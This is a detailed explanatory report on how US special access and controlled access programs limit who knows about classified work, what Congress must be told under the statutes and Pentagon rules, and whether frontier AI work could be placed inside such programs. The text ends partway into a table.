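# Special access programs and compartmented oversight: how the US government keeps programs from most overseers, and whether frontier AI work could be placed inside them

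## What a special access program is and who can create one

A special access program (SAP) is classified US government work with tighter limits on access than its classification level normally requires. Each program has its own list of people who may know about it. A general or government lawyer with a Top Secret clearance can't see any of the program unless they are on that list, and neither can a legislator. The Department of Defense uses SAPs to protect advanced weapons, technologies and military operations. The intelligence agencies run their own version under another name.

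Scientific and technological matters can qualify for this protection if they bear on national security. An authorized official could therefore, in principle, use such a list to limit who has access to work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones). How the lists operate determines who would know about that work and who could check it.

### Clearances and access lists

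Classification rests mostly on presidential orders rather than statutes. President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels according to the harm to national security that an official could reasonably expect from a leak. That harm is damage for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret information, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret information. The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe the damage. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced, a condition that matters for technology that private companies develop with their own money. Officials may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency or to avoid embarrassment, but that ban does little good unless somebody who can see the documents is willing to invoke it.

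A clearance is an agency's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. Access also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that the person's duties require the information. In ordinary classified work, a colleague who holds the document can usually decide on the spot whether someone has a need to know. Under the order, agencies should make classified information as accessible as possible to people who meet all three conditions.

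In an invented example, a Navy program called LANTERN is building a Top Secret sensor that finds submarines. An engineer in another Navy laboratory has a Top Secret clearance and knows more than anyone about the type of battery the sensor uses, including what makes it catch fire. If LANTERN were ordinary Top Secret work, the sensor team could ask for her help right away. Because it is a SAP, someone must first submit a program access request for her. If the official who controls the access list approves it, she signs a nondisclosure agreement for the program and a security officer briefs her on LANTERN. People in the field call this being read in (the Pentagon's formal word is "indoctrination"). Until then, her clearance doesn't give her access to the program. If LANTERN's existence is also secret, she can't volunteer to help, because nobody may tell her about the sensor.

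So the program can use what she knows about the fires only if someone inside already suspects that they need her. The same is true of an auditor or a lawyer whose job is to find other people's mistakes.

### The kinds of program

Officials may admit that LANTERN exists if it is an acknowledged SAP, though its details stay classified. If it is an unacknowledged SAP, they may not reveal its existence to anyone who isn't authorized to know of it. The Secretary of Defense can also waive the normal reporting to Congress for an unacknowledged program, on the ground that reporting would harm national security. LANTERN would then be a waived SAP, and the Pentagon would tell only a few senior members and staff of the oversight committees about it. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), its instruction for running SAPs day to day,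 states that waived programs "remain subject to congressional oversight".

A person briefed on LANTERN may still not see all of it, because a program can be divided into compartments, each with its own access list. One compartment might cover the sensor's range and another the places where the Navy has put it. The Pentagon arranges its SAPs in tiers, with umbrellas at the top, then compartments, then sub-compartments, and it counts each of these as a SAP. Some protect no secret of their own and exist only to organize the ones below them (the instruction's term is "structural SAPs"). A public count of Pentagon SAPs would therefore not show how many secret projects there are.

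The intelligence agencies call their SAPs controlled access programs (CAPs). The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees those agencies, establishes CAPs under a separate directive from the director's office, *Controlled Access Programs*. The top level consists of control systems such as Special Intelligence, which covers intercepted communications. As with SAPs, there are compartments and sub-compartments below that level. One provision of the U.S. Code on congressional oversight uses the single term "classified program" for SAPs, CAPs and the Pentagon's "alternative compensatory control measures".

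The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency normally oversees how companies with classified contracts protect their secrets. A carve-out relieves the agency of that duty on a SAP, and another office takes it over.

### Who may create one

Section 4.3 of the 2009 order lets six officials create SAPs: the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General, and the secretaries of Defense, State, Homeland Security and Energy. Their principal deputies can also create them, which makes twelve people. The Director of National Intelligence is responsible for creating programs about intelligence sources, methods and activities, except for military operational, strategic and tactical programs. The directors of the CIA and the National Security Agency are not among the twelve, nor are the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

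The President can add to this list, because it applies "unless otherwise authorized by the President". The intelligence directive also mentions SAPs under the purview of the National Security Council, the President's forum for security policy, and gives covert action as an example. The Director of National Intelligence's rules for CAPs do not apply to those SAPs.

An important subject is not enough to justify a SAP. Unless a statute requires the program, the official must make a specific finding with two parts:

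1. The threat to particular information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional.
2. The normal criteria for deciding who may see information at that level are not sufficient to protect it.

Both conditions must hold, so a design that a foreign spy service badly wants fails the test if ordinary Top Secret handling would keep it safe. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) sets nearly the same test. The threat or vulnerability must be exceptional, and "collateral" (ordinary) security must be insufficient. The number of people with access to a program must be reasonably small, and the officials must keep the number of programs at an "absolute minimum".

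The heads of the departments that want the programs judge whether these limits are met. The order sets no figure for "absolute minimum" or "reasonably small". Nobody outside the department has to agree with the finding, though the U.S. Code separately requires notice to Congress and a 30-day wait for Pentagon programs. The department's head or principal deputy must also review each program every year to decide whether it still qualifies.

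Some executive branch officials outside a department can get information about its SAPs. The National Security Advisor can ask for a briefing on any or all of them. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that oversees classification across the government, has a right of access, but a department can limit it to ISOO's director and one other employee, or to the director alone if a program is extraordinarily sensitive. One or two people could check a program's paperwork, but it is hard to see how they could judge whether a large technical program needed its secrecy, let alone whether it was well run.

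At the Pentagon, an official who is not one of the twelve can also approve some SAPs. Under the department's 2024 instruction, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may add or abolish an umbrella, and the Deputy Secretary approves any SAP that protects "new and novel" information. Other compartments and sub-compartments need only the approval of the director of the Pentagon's Special Access Program Central Office (SAPCO), which manages SAPs for the Deputy Secretary. Yet each compartment counts as a SAP. The department presumably reasons that rearranging secrets whose protection the Deputy Secretary has already approved does not create a program in the order's sense. That seems a fair reading, but it lets an official the order doesn't mention decide much of the structure.

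The order was still in force in late 2026. In August of that year, ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, signed new procedures for the panel that hears appeals over classification. His announcement, *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), describes the classification rules as "defined by Executive Order 13526". ISOO's list of official notices, as of December 4, 2026, includes new classification guidance from as late as September but no successor order. A President could replace the order at any time without a vote in Congress. The intelligence directive covers this possibility by referring to the order "or any successor document".

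### How Congress came to legislate

SAPs are older than the present classification order. President Ronald Reagan's *Executive Order 12356* (White House, 1982) already had a section on them. During the 1980s some lawmakers began to worry that oversight of these programs was too weak and that the "black budget", the money for secret programs, was growing. The Congressional Research Service (1989), which does research for Congress, wrote of the budget's "perceived growth". People outside the programs had no good way to add up the figures and confirm it.

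This worry led to a law on December 4, 1987, when the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) required the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress on all existing SAPs and to give notice and justification of new ones every year. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the first report had to cover five fiscal years and state how much the President had requested for the Pentagon's SAPs in each. Legislators probably asked for these totals because they did not already have them in one place.

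The 1987 provision, now section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, made reporting to Congress on SAPs a statutory requirement. Until then, what the Pentagon told Congress about SAPs as a class had depended largely on the executive branch's own rules and on what individual committees could extract. A President can rewrite an executive order but cannot repeal a statute, and section 4.3 of the 2009 order expressly leaves the requirements of section 119 in place. The law gave the committees information and some time to react to it, but no vote on whether a program should be a SAP. The Congressional Research Service saw a "natural tension" between people who want access for oversight and people who fear that military secrets will reach adversaries, and the statute did not fully satisfy either group.

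### Why the evidence is thin

Special access programs are secret by design, so there is little evidence about individual ones, but reliable figures are missing even for ordinary classification. The last government-wide counts are for 2017, according to Lauren Harper, who argues for less secrecy in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. ISOO reported 58,501 original decisions to classify something that year and 49 million derivative ones, in which somebody carries an existing classification over into a new document. It then stopped publishing the totals because the agencies' data were so poor and inconsistent. Even accurate counts of classification decisions would reveal little about the number of SAPs.

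Public knowledge of particular programs comes mostly from those that failed, leaked or grew old enough for the government to declassify, so it is risky to generalize from them. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a hundred programs ran, five became public and four of those five were scandals. The true number of scandals might be four, or it might be sixty. A well-run program that is still secret leaves no public trace, and neither does a badly run one whose overseers never found out. Declassification adds its own bias, because the agency that ran a program usually has a say in what is released. The known cases can show that a certain kind of failure is possible, and sometimes how it happened, but not how common it is.

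How evidence about these programs became public affects what it can show. The many written rules are good evidence of what officials must do, but not of whether they do it. Security inspections can show whether a contractor protects its secrets properly, but little about whether the work is lawful or any good. The most detailed accounts come from official inquiries, whose investigators could read the documents and question the people involved. But an inquiry usually begins because something has already gone wrong, so this evidence is biased toward troubled programs. Reviews of the whole system avoid some of that bias by also covering programs that work well, but they lose most of the detail.

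Testimony without documents is weaker evidence, because it shows only what a witness will assert, perhaps under oath, and people outside the program often cannot check it. The public record on classified AI work consists largely of government documents and news reports, which show that some work exists but little about its content. Cost estimates and scenario studies go beyond the record. They are arguments about what a government could hide, and their worth depends on their assumptions.

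## What the law and Pentagon rules require Congress to be told

Congress's right to be told about the Pentagon's special access programs (SAPs) rests mainly on section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The executive branch has a lot of say over how the law works, because the statute doesn't define a SAP and lets the Secretary of Defense decide when full reporting would do harm. The Pentagon set out its own rules in September 2024, in a directive on SAP policy and an instruction for running SAPs day to day. These rules mostly match the statute, but they match it poorly on when a new secret counts as a new program.

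None of this covers the intelligence agencies' CAPs, which have notification rules of their own.

### The reports and notices in section 119

Suppose the Navy wants to start LANTERN, the invented sensor that finds submarines. Under subsection (f), the Pentagon must notify the defense committees and then wait 30 days before starting the program. Those committees are the Armed Services Committee, the Appropriations Committee and the Appropriations defense subcommittee in each chamber. Congress added the waiting period in 1990, and it took effect in October 1991. Under the original 1987 text, the Pentagon could have started the program and told the committees in the next yearly report. Thirty days is a short time to judge a sensor, but it gives a chairman who objects time to call the Secretary, and the chairman's committee helps decide whether the program gets any money.

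Subsection (b) requires the Secretary to report new SAPs to the same committees by February 1 of each year. For each one, the Secretary must give notice that it is a SAP, justify that status, estimate the total cost and identify existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission. The last item is a sensible precaution, because two teams on separate access lists could spend years building the same thing, and the committees are among the few places where somebody might see both programs.

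The larger annual report, required by subsection (a), is due by March 1 and covers every SAP in the budget. It gives the total amount requested for SAPs. For each program, it gives a brief description, the major milestones and the actual cost in each past year. It also estimates each program's total cost and its cost in the current year, the budget year and the four years after that. If LANTERN's estimated total cost rose from $2 billion to $3 billion between one report and the next (the figures are invented), a staff member with both reports could see the increase. The reports might not show whether the sensor works, because the statute doesn't require test results. It also doesn't require a legal opinion on what the program does.

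The other notices cover changes. The Secretary must report to the committees at least 14 days before the Pentagon changes a SAP's classification or makes classified information about it public. The report must describe the planned change, the reasons for it and any planned announcement. In exceptional circumstances the report can come later, but it must still precede the change and explain the delay. If the department changes its criteria for designating SAPs, it must promptly tell the committees and say why.

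### The annual reports are no longer compulsory

Both annual reports are still in the text of section 119, but the Pentagon has had no duty under that section to send them since the end of 2021. The law that ended the duty appears in a note elsewhere in Title 10 of the U.S. Code. In 2015 Congress decided that many Pentagon reports required by the annual defense acts would end in November 2017. In 2016 it postponed that end date to December 31, 2021 for a long list of them, including the two on SAPs.

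SAPs do not seem to have been the target. The Section 809 Panel's *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2018) describes efforts since the 1990s to stop reports to Congress from piling up. The panel, which advised on defense purchasing rules, did not include the SAP reports among those it recommended repealing. It also argued that an expiry date forces Congress to decide actively whether to keep a report. Congress has made such decisions, including one in December 2022 to keep a report on how the Pentagon divides up its depot maintenance work. Its changes to the list through 2024 did not preserve the SAP reports, and a copy of the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* section, last checked for updates by its publisher in August 2026, shows no amendment since 2001.

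The Pentagon may still send the reports. Under the Department of Defense's instruction, the offices that oversee SAPs contribute to reports to Congress "as required", and the department will comply with all congressional reporting requirements. But that doesn't cover a report the law no longer requires. A stronger reason to expect some continuity is that the department also promises, in the same instruction, to give the committees any additional budget materials they request within their jurisdiction. An appropriator who misses the old cost tables can ask for them, and can create problems for a program whose managers refuse. So something like the old reports probably still reaches the committees. If so, this depends on habit and bargaining, and a future Secretary could stop it without breaking section 119.

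### Who hears about a waived program

Subsection (e) lets the Secretary omit information from the annual reports and the notices of classification changes after determining, case by case, that including it "would adversely affect the national security". The Secretary must then give the omitted information and the justification for the waiver to the chair and the ranking minority member (the senior member from the other party) of each defense committee.

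The six bodies have two leaders each, for a total of 12 posts. Fewer than 12 people may hold them, because one person can lead both the full Appropriations Committee and its defense subcommittee. If that were true for both parties in both chambers, eight of the 535 voting members of Congress would hold all 12 posts.

The waiver does not cover the duty to report changes in the criteria for SAPs or the 30-day wait. The parallel law for SAPs on nuclear security, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, expressly lets the official in charge waive the waiting rule as well. Section 119 has no such clause, so on its face the Pentagon must notify "the defense committees" of even a waived program before starting it. The Pentagon presumably notifies the committees' leaders on behalf of the other members, since its own rules exclude the other members. The statute does not address whether notifying the leaders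 is enough.

The Secretary must inform the 12 leaders only when withholding something from a report that section 119 requires. Because the annual reporting requirement has expired, a strict reader could conclude that the Secretary has little left to waive and no longer has to give the leaders a yearly update. The Pentagon evidently considers the waiver power still in effect, because its 2024 instruction cites section 119 as the authority for waived SAPs. But what the leaders are entitled to hear about a waived program after its first notice now depends heavily on Pentagon policy.

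That policy is more generous than the statute in its treatment of staff. Under the instruction, access extends to each committee's chair, ranking member and staff directors, plus one designated security manager. The instruction also covers the intelligence committees, but only for SAPs that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary has designated as intelligence or intelligence related. For a weapon or a sensor like LANTERN, that would normally leave the defense committees. If each has a majority and a minority staff director, five posts per committee qualify. That makes 20 posts, or 30 if the appropriators' subcommittees count separately, and elected members hold at most 12 of them.

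Staff directors matter more than their place in the list suggests. For waived programs, the Pentagon presents its written budget justifications only to them, and they have more time to study costs than a committee chair, who also has constituents, votes and perhaps a hundred other programs to think about.

### Other members, staff and auditors

Many more members of Congress may have access to SAPs that are not waived. Under the instruction, every member of a defense committee may have access to all unwaived SAPs within the committee's jurisdiction. Access to an umbrella SAP includes access to everything under it except waived sub-compartments.

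| Who | SAPs that are not waived | Waived SAPs |
|---|---|---|
| Chair and ranking member of a defense committee | Yes | Yes |
| Other members of the committee | Yes | Only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves |
| Committee professional staff | One for each party, subject to SAPCO's approval | Staff directors and one security manager; others need the Secretary's or Deputy Secretary's approval |
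| Members and professional staff outside the defense and intelligence committees | Possible, after SAPCO consults the chair and ranking member | Only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves |
| One professional aide to each of the four congressional leaders | Yes, subject to SAPCO's approval | Unclear |
| A member's personal staff | No | No |
| Government Accountability Office | Eligible staff, for specific projects | No separate rule |

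The entry for the leaders' aides is unclear because two paragraphs of the instruction conflict. One gives these four people access to "all DoD SAPs", while the other restricts waived SAPs to the committee leaders and a few of their staff unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves wider access.

If a legislator outside the committees asks to see a program and the chair or ranking member objects, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides. An executive branch official therefore settles a disagreement within Congress about what one of its members may know. There is some reason for this, since someone has to break the tie and the Pentagon holds the documents, but that official also runs the department the member wants to examine.

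The ban on personal staff means that members can't get help with SAPs from the aides in their own offices, whom they often rely on for defense questions. A committee member must depend on the committee's professional staff, and each party gets one such staffer for all the unwaived SAPs in the committee's jurisdiction.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, could supply some of the missing expertise. Its staff can gain access for a specific project, and SAPCO consults the committee leaders first unless legislation has already assigned the GAO the task. Auditors can therefore study a program that someone already wants examined, but they could not easily search all special access programs for one in trouble.

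Nearly everything Congress is told about SAPs passes through SAPCO. Pentagon employees must notify the office when they intend to brief a legislator on a SAP, and it accredits the secure rooms in the Capitol where members read the documents. Contractors face a stricter rule under the Department of Defense's directive: no contractor or consultant may give SAP material to a member of Congress or staff without the approval of SAPCO's director. So a LANTERN contractor worried by test results can't give them to a committee chair without that approval, even if both are read in. Pentagon officials have an obvious reason to want one office to track what information leaves the building, but the arrangement also lets that office learn of awkward conversations before they happen.

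### How a new secret enters the system

Suppose LANTERN's engineers discover that the sensor can also distinguish between submarines of the same class. The Navy wants SAP protection for this discovery, so it asks SAPCO to create a "SAP project". SAPCO assigns the project a number and normally places it in the Transitional Repository, a standing umbrella for secrets entering or leaving the system.

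The Navy must submit a plan within 45 days. The plan must describe the secret in plain language, explain why ordinary security is insufficient, propose whether to acknowledge the SAP, and say where in the structure the secret belongs. It must also include criteria for ending the protection and a recommendation on sharing with foreign governments. The instruction does not include a cost estimate in the plan's minimum contents, although section 119's report on new programs covers cost.

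A working group then assesses the plan. SAPCO's director chairs it, and the other voting members run the equivalent offices for four under secretaries, the military departments, the special operations staff and the Joint Staff. The department's lawyers, budget office and cost analysts are also represented but have no vote. Disputes go to a Senior Review Group and, if it can't resolve them, to the SAP Oversight Committee, which the Deputy Secretary chairs.

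If no one has made a decision or granted a waiver within 210 days, the project automatically moves toward termination. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can extend the deadline for a project that would create a new umbrella. Moving toward termination by default is a good rule, because temporary arrangements in many bureaucracies can last for years when no one gets around to ending them.

Most successful projects probably do not become new programs. Under the instruction, new umbrellas and compartments should be rare, and officials should put new secrets into existing SAPs with similar contents wherever possible. SAPCO's director could therefore place the submarine discovery inside LANTERN if the working group agreed. If the group decided the discovery was "new and novel", the Deputy Secretary would have to approve a SAP for it. Neither document defines "new and novel".

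The preference makes sense because dozens of tiny programs, each with its own list, would make it harder for people with related secrets to work together and for Congress to keep track. But additions get less scrutiny. The directive requires the Pentagon's General Counsel to review a project plan that leads to a new umbrella, compartment or sub-compartment. It doesn't require this review for a plan that adds information to an existing SAP.

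### Does the 30-day wait apply to a compartment?

Section 119 requires a 30-day wait for any new SAP, but the instruction states the wait only for a new umbrella. Since the Pentagon also counts each compartment as a SAP, the statute seems to require the wait for new compartments too.

Under the instruction, after the Deputy Secretary makes a decision, SAPCO informs the defense committees of changes to the information that SAPs protect. It also informs the intelligence committees if the information concerns intelligence. This notice has no waiting period, whereas the statute's 30 days give the committees a chance to object before the work begins.

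The department could reasonably reply that the umbrella is the "program" the statute refers to and that the compartments are just its internal divisions. For the purpose of the annual report, Section 119 defines a new SAP as one that no earlier notice and justification has covered. If the department's notice about an umbrella described the kinds of secrets that would go into it, a later compartment might already be covered. Committee members with access to the umbrella also get access to the new compartment automatically, so the shortcut doesn't hide it from them.

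That reply works fairly well for ordinary programs but badly for waived ones. Automatic access stops at a waived sub-compartment, so most committee members who know about the umbrella would not see what officials had added under it. The reply also depends on the notice about the umbrella having been specific. If an umbrella covered something as broad as undersea warfare, officials could add many different projects, including an AI model that directs LANTERN's searches, without creating another umbrella.

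The department could instead say that the instruction doesn't list every legal duty. The statute binds the Pentagon whether or not an internal document repeats it, and SAPCO may well observe the 30-day wait for new compartments too. But then it is odd that the instruction states the wait for umbrellas and omits it for new compartments, which are much more common.

A similar question is whether placing a project in the Transitional Repository counts as starting a program. The directive defines "establishment" as the start of SAP protections, including protections for information that officials add to an existing SAP. A project seems to get at least some of those protections as soon as SAPCO places it in the repository, where it can remain for 210 days. Neither document requires notice to Congress at that point. The Pentagon could fairly call the project a proposal and say that no program has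 begun, but whether that is right depends on what "initiated" means, and section 119 doesn't define it.

The most likely explanation is that the department treats the umbrella as the unit that triggers the wait, though neither the directive nor the instruction gives a legal argument for doing so. The practical harm may be small if the committees have accepted that reading. Otherwise, the Pentagon's structure lets it start many SAPs in a way the statute's plain words forbid.

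### The lighter restriction in section 119a

In December 2016 Congress extended most of this scheme to another kind of restricted work through section 119a of the U.S. Code, *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*. The Pentagon uses these lighter restrictions when it wants tighter control than ordinary classification gives but doesn't want to create a SAP. Without a reporting rule, officials could have avoided section 119 by using these measures instead of a SAP.

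The Secretary must give the defense committees the same kinds of annual reports and notices, and has the same power to limit information to their leaders. The 30-day wait also applies, unless waiting would cause "exceptionally grave damage". In that case the Secretary can start the program at once, but must then notify the committees within 10 days and explain why it could not wait. Because this exception is written into the law, it is harder to argue that section 119 contains an unwritten one.

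The act that set the 2021 end date for the SAP reports also created section 119a, in its next section, but its list of expiring reports does not include those required by 119a. As a result, the law still requires the Pentagon to give Congress a yearly account of its lightly restricted programs, while the matching duty in section 119 for its most secret ones has lapsed. This difference was probably unintended.

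On December 27, 2021, four days before the SAP reports lapsed, Congress also added a subsection to 119a that forbids the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from taking any action that would limit the defense committees' access to classified programs, including SAPs. The subsection protects the access the committees had on that date and their access to later programs within their jurisdiction.

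Read broadly, this would make it unlawful to turn an ordinary SAP into a waived one, since most committee members would lose access, and it might even call new waivers into question. But Congress left subsection (e) of section 119 in place, and lawyers usually try to read two statutes so that both keep some effect. The Pentagon could defend the waiver by arguing that a committee still has access when its chair and ranking member do, though "the committees" would then mean only two people from each.

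Closed programs raise the same problem. The instruction lets the Pentagon archive a retired SAP whose contents it still considers sensitive. Access through an umbrella then ends, and only the relevant SAP offices keep theirs, though they can let others in to inform current work. The archiving rule makes no exception for Congress. If officials applied it literally, a committee investigating why LANTERN had failed would need SAPCO's permission to see a program it had once overseen. The 2021 provision seems to forbid that result.

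### How strong is the oversight of waived programs?

Defenders of the waiver can fairly say that some members of Congress are still told. These are the chairs and ranking members of the committees that authorize and fund the Pentagon. Each pair comes from different parties, so an administration can't confine the information to its allies. They can also privately threaten to cut a program's budget, which may influence it more than a public hearing would. Each additional person told adds some risk of a leak, and for a few programs a leak could ruin years of work or get people killed. The instruction also requires the SAP Oversight Committee to review all waived SAPs each year and decide whether they still need that status.

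The yearly review is useful because a waiver that nobody revisited could last indefinitely. But all 20 members of the Oversight Committee are Pentagon officials, including leaders of the armed services whose programs come before it. They know the programs well and have good reasons to want to end wasteful secrecy, since commanders can't plan to use weapons that are hidden from them. They have less reason to ask whether a legislator should know more. The review is about whether a program still needs the restriction, and the department doesn't have to show that the program is well run to keep it waived.

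Party balance helps only if the two leaders have the time and knowledge to notice a problem. They can't discuss a waived program with the rest of their committee or consult an outside engineer who isn't read in. An objection from one of them may have influence in private, but that leader can't publicly build a majority using facts that colleagues aren't allowed to hear. Telling only these leaders probably works best against simple abuses that an experienced politician would recognize, and it is much less effective against technical mistakes.

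According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), Congress generally supported the amounts and purposes of the Pentagon's request for classified programs in fiscal year 2024, though some members worried that classification might hinder oversight. This support does not settle the argument about oversight, because one would expect the same result whether the committees had examined the programs and found them sound or had lacked the information to object.

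Records that could help decide between these possibilities should exist, because the directive requires SAPCO to keep a record of the SAP information it provides to Congress. The rules alone can't show whether officials complied, but someone with access to those records could compare the date of each notice with the date work began, check whether the annual reports stopped after 2021, and count how many people were told about each waived program.

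## The separate rules for intelligence agencies and the White House

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) runs HALYARD, an invented program that intercepts radio signals from the submarines that the Navy's LANTERN sensor finds. HALYARD protects an intelligence source, so it would normally be a controlled access program (CAP) rather than a Pentagon SAP. The Director of National Intelligence would have to approve it, and different congressional committees would hear about it under a different law.

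### How the Director controls CAPs

Only the Director or the principal deputy may now create, change or end a CAP at any level, from a whole control system down to a sub-compartment. This rule is in Intelligence Community Directive 906, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has revised since 2015. The 2015 version let program managers in the agencies create compartments themselves. They were supposed to request validation 15 business days beforehand, but if that wasn't feasible, they could request it up to five business days afterward. HALYARD's managers could then have opened a compartment on a Monday and asked for validation the following Monday. Now the NSA must request approval and wait for it. This is stricter than the Pentagon's system, in which SAPCO's director can approve many compartments.

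The current directive takes effect on "the date of signature", but its text doesn't give that date. It cites an ODNI memorandum of February 23, 2022, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) still described the 2015 rules on April 20 of that year. The Director therefore probably signed the directive after April 20, perhaps in response to the law on CAPs that Congress had passed in March.

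Unless a statute requires the program, the Director must make the same two-part finding as for any other SAP. The detailed written justification must also cover whether another way of limiting access would work. Officials must also consider whether a CAP would keep information from people who need it for planning or operations, which is the problem LANTERN had with the battery engineer.

An unacknowledged CAP must pass a harder test. Knowing that the program exists must reveal something about the protected information, and the ordinary classification level must be unable to protect that information. HALYARD might qualify if a foreign navy could infer from the program's existence alone that someone was reading its signals. In another passage, the directive requires a compelling case that openness would expose a capability, a decision or a fragile source. The information must also be so narrow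 that it is unlikely to help any officer who doesn't already have access. That last condition is sensible, but officials have to guess what outsiders could do with the information without being able to ask them.

ODNI's central office for CAPs, the counterpart of SAPCO, keeps a registry of every control system, compartment and sub-compartment. A database called Scattered Castles records who has access to them. Cleared people who need the information are generally eligible, but the Director or principal deputy can limit access to a fixed number of people or to a list of specific names and positions. The 2015 directive used an old intelligence term, "bigot lists", for lists by name or position. An investigator with full access to the registry and the database could in principle find every CAP and everyone with access to it.

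Each year a Senior Review Group of officials from the intelligence agencies examines all the CAPs. It reports to an Oversight Committee of the agencies' deputies, which advises the Director. The Director or principal deputy must then revalidate each CAP or end it. When a CAP ends, officials can move its contents into another CAP instead of returning them to ordinary classification. For an unacknowledged CAP, the agency must explain each year why it still meets that test. Agencies must also consider at least quarterly whether each of their CAPs should continue.

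The weakness of this arrangement is that it relies heavily on two people. The principal deputy, or someone the principal deputy chooses, chairs the Oversight Committee. The principal deputy can also approve the committee's recommendations and exempt a program from any provision of the directive, including the registry. The chair can keep committee members out of particular programs. One official could therefore recommend HALYARD, approve it, leave it off the registry and decide which colleagues may know about it. Exemptions need a new justification every year, but the same two officials judge it.

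There is still a good case for centralizing the decision. The Director oversees 18 agencies and has less reason to protect HALYARD than the head of the NSA does. The Director's staff can also notice when two agencies are hiding the same kind of work from each other, which a program manager in either agency could easily miss.

### What Congress hears about a CAP

A 2017 provision required a yearly certification of CAPs to the intelligence committees, according to the legal publisher Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 3315*. Congress repealed that provision on March 15, 2022, in the same act that created a much fuller law, *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* (section 3091a of Title 50 of the U.S. Code).

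The Congressional Research Service traces the change to a concern that agencies were overclassifying intelligence and keeping it from people who needed it for their work. Legislators also wanted to better understand the programs' purposes and effects. On this account, Congress worried about waste and poor sharing at least as much as about abuse.

An agency head must notify Congress before establishing a CAP, a compartment or a sub-compartment. Because the law names all three levels, it avoids the argument under section 119 over whether a new compartment counts as a new program. But the law sets no waiting period after the notice. The NSA could send its notice about HALYARD in the morning and the Director could approve the program that afternoon. A legislator who objected the next day would have to stop an existing program, which is usually harder than preventing a new one.

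The Director must brief Congress on each CAP at least twice a year, and whenever one of the committees or a congressional leader asks. Each briefing must describe the program's activity and document how its results match the requirements set for it. Section 119 has no similar requirements.

In the yearly reports on CAPs, each agency lists its active compartments and sub-compartments and those it has ended. The Director certifies whether the decisions to create, keep, change or end them were justified, gives the reasons and identifies the officer who controls each program. The law doesn't require these reports to include costs. The 2022 act required a separate baseline report, which covered each program's annual funding, starting date, rationale and current use. Since that report, the committees have presumably tracked spending through the classified budget, where a small compartment may be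 hard to pick out.

The recipients are the two intelligence committees, the two Appropriations Committees and the four congressional leaders (the Speaker, the House minority leader and the Senate majority and minority leaders). The armed services committees are not on the list, although nine of the 18 intelligence agencies belong to the Pentagon. The 2021 addition to section 119a partly protects the access those committees already had, and some legislators sit on both kinds of committee. But section 3091a doesn't require anyone to tell the armed services committees that HALYARD has begun.

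Section 3091a also has no general waiver. Under section 119, the Secretary of Defense can limit reports on a sensitive SAP to the committees' leaders, but the Director has no such power over CAPs. An earlier draft from October 2021, in the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021), would have let the Director waive advance notice of a compartment case by case. The committees would have learned of the waiver within two days and received the full notice within 30 days. The draft would also have limited the twice-yearly briefings to the intelligence committees' chairs and ranking members and the staff they chose.

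Neither limit is in the enacted law, so an administration would struggle to argue that Congress meant to leave an unwritten waiver in place, though it might try. Section 3092, the next section of the Code, requires agencies to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities in general, but only with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. Congress didn't repeat that phrase in section 3091a. An agency and a committee chair could narrow the audience with less confrontation by agreeing informally on who attends a briefing, and nothing in the text clearly prevents this.

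In December 2024 Congress barred agencies from spending money from the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget, on a CAP or compartment until the responsible agency head has sent the required notice. The bar applies only to programs and compartments established on or after December 23, 2024. If the NSA had opened a HALYARD compartment in 2023 without sending notice, it would have broken the notice rule, but the bar wouldn't cut off the money. The bar also doesn't cover the Military Intelligence Program, a separate budget for the armed forces' own intelligence needs.

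### Moving a capability out of a CAP

Suppose the NSA gives HALYARD's best receiver to the Navy, which puts it in a LANTERN compartment. The receiver is unchanged, but the defense committees now oversee it under section 119 instead of the intelligence committees under section 3091a. If the Pentagon has waived normal reporting for that compartment, only a few leaders and staff may know about it. An agency could therefore avoid a committee's questions about a piece of equipment by transferring it.

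The 2024 amendments address this by requiring an agency head to notify the intelligence and Appropriations committees and the congressional leaders before moving a capability from a CAP to another CAP, to a SAP or to anything else outside the program. The head can skip the advance notice only if the move is needed to deal with an urgent counterintelligence problem, such as a suspected spy inside HALYARD, or to maintain access during a reorganization.

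Both exceptions have an obvious use, but the agency head decides when they apply, and the provision doesn't require notice afterward. The yearly list would show if the NSA closed the HALYARD compartment after the move, but if the agency kept it open for a lesser receiver, the list would look the same and the committees would depend on the next briefing to learn what had been moved. Section 3091a also doesn't require notice when an agency moves a capability the other way, from a SAP into an existing CAP compartment.

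Very little is publicly known about whether agencies comply with these rules. The law doesn't require a public count of notices, late notices or uses of the exceptions. The Congressional Research Service published its account five weeks after the 2022 act, and it describes the new duties but not how agencies were performing them. Congress added the spending bar and the transfer rule less than three years later, without giving a reason in the amendments. Legislators might have learned of some programs too late, or they might have seen a loophole and closed it before anyone used it.

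### Other departments and the White House

Two more laws cover most of the rest of the government. Section 3348 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1993, applies to SAPs in departments such as State, Justice and Homeland Security. Congress created section 3348a, titled *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, in the same 2022 act as section 3091a.

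| Law | Programs covered | Who is told | Before a program starts | Power to limit reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
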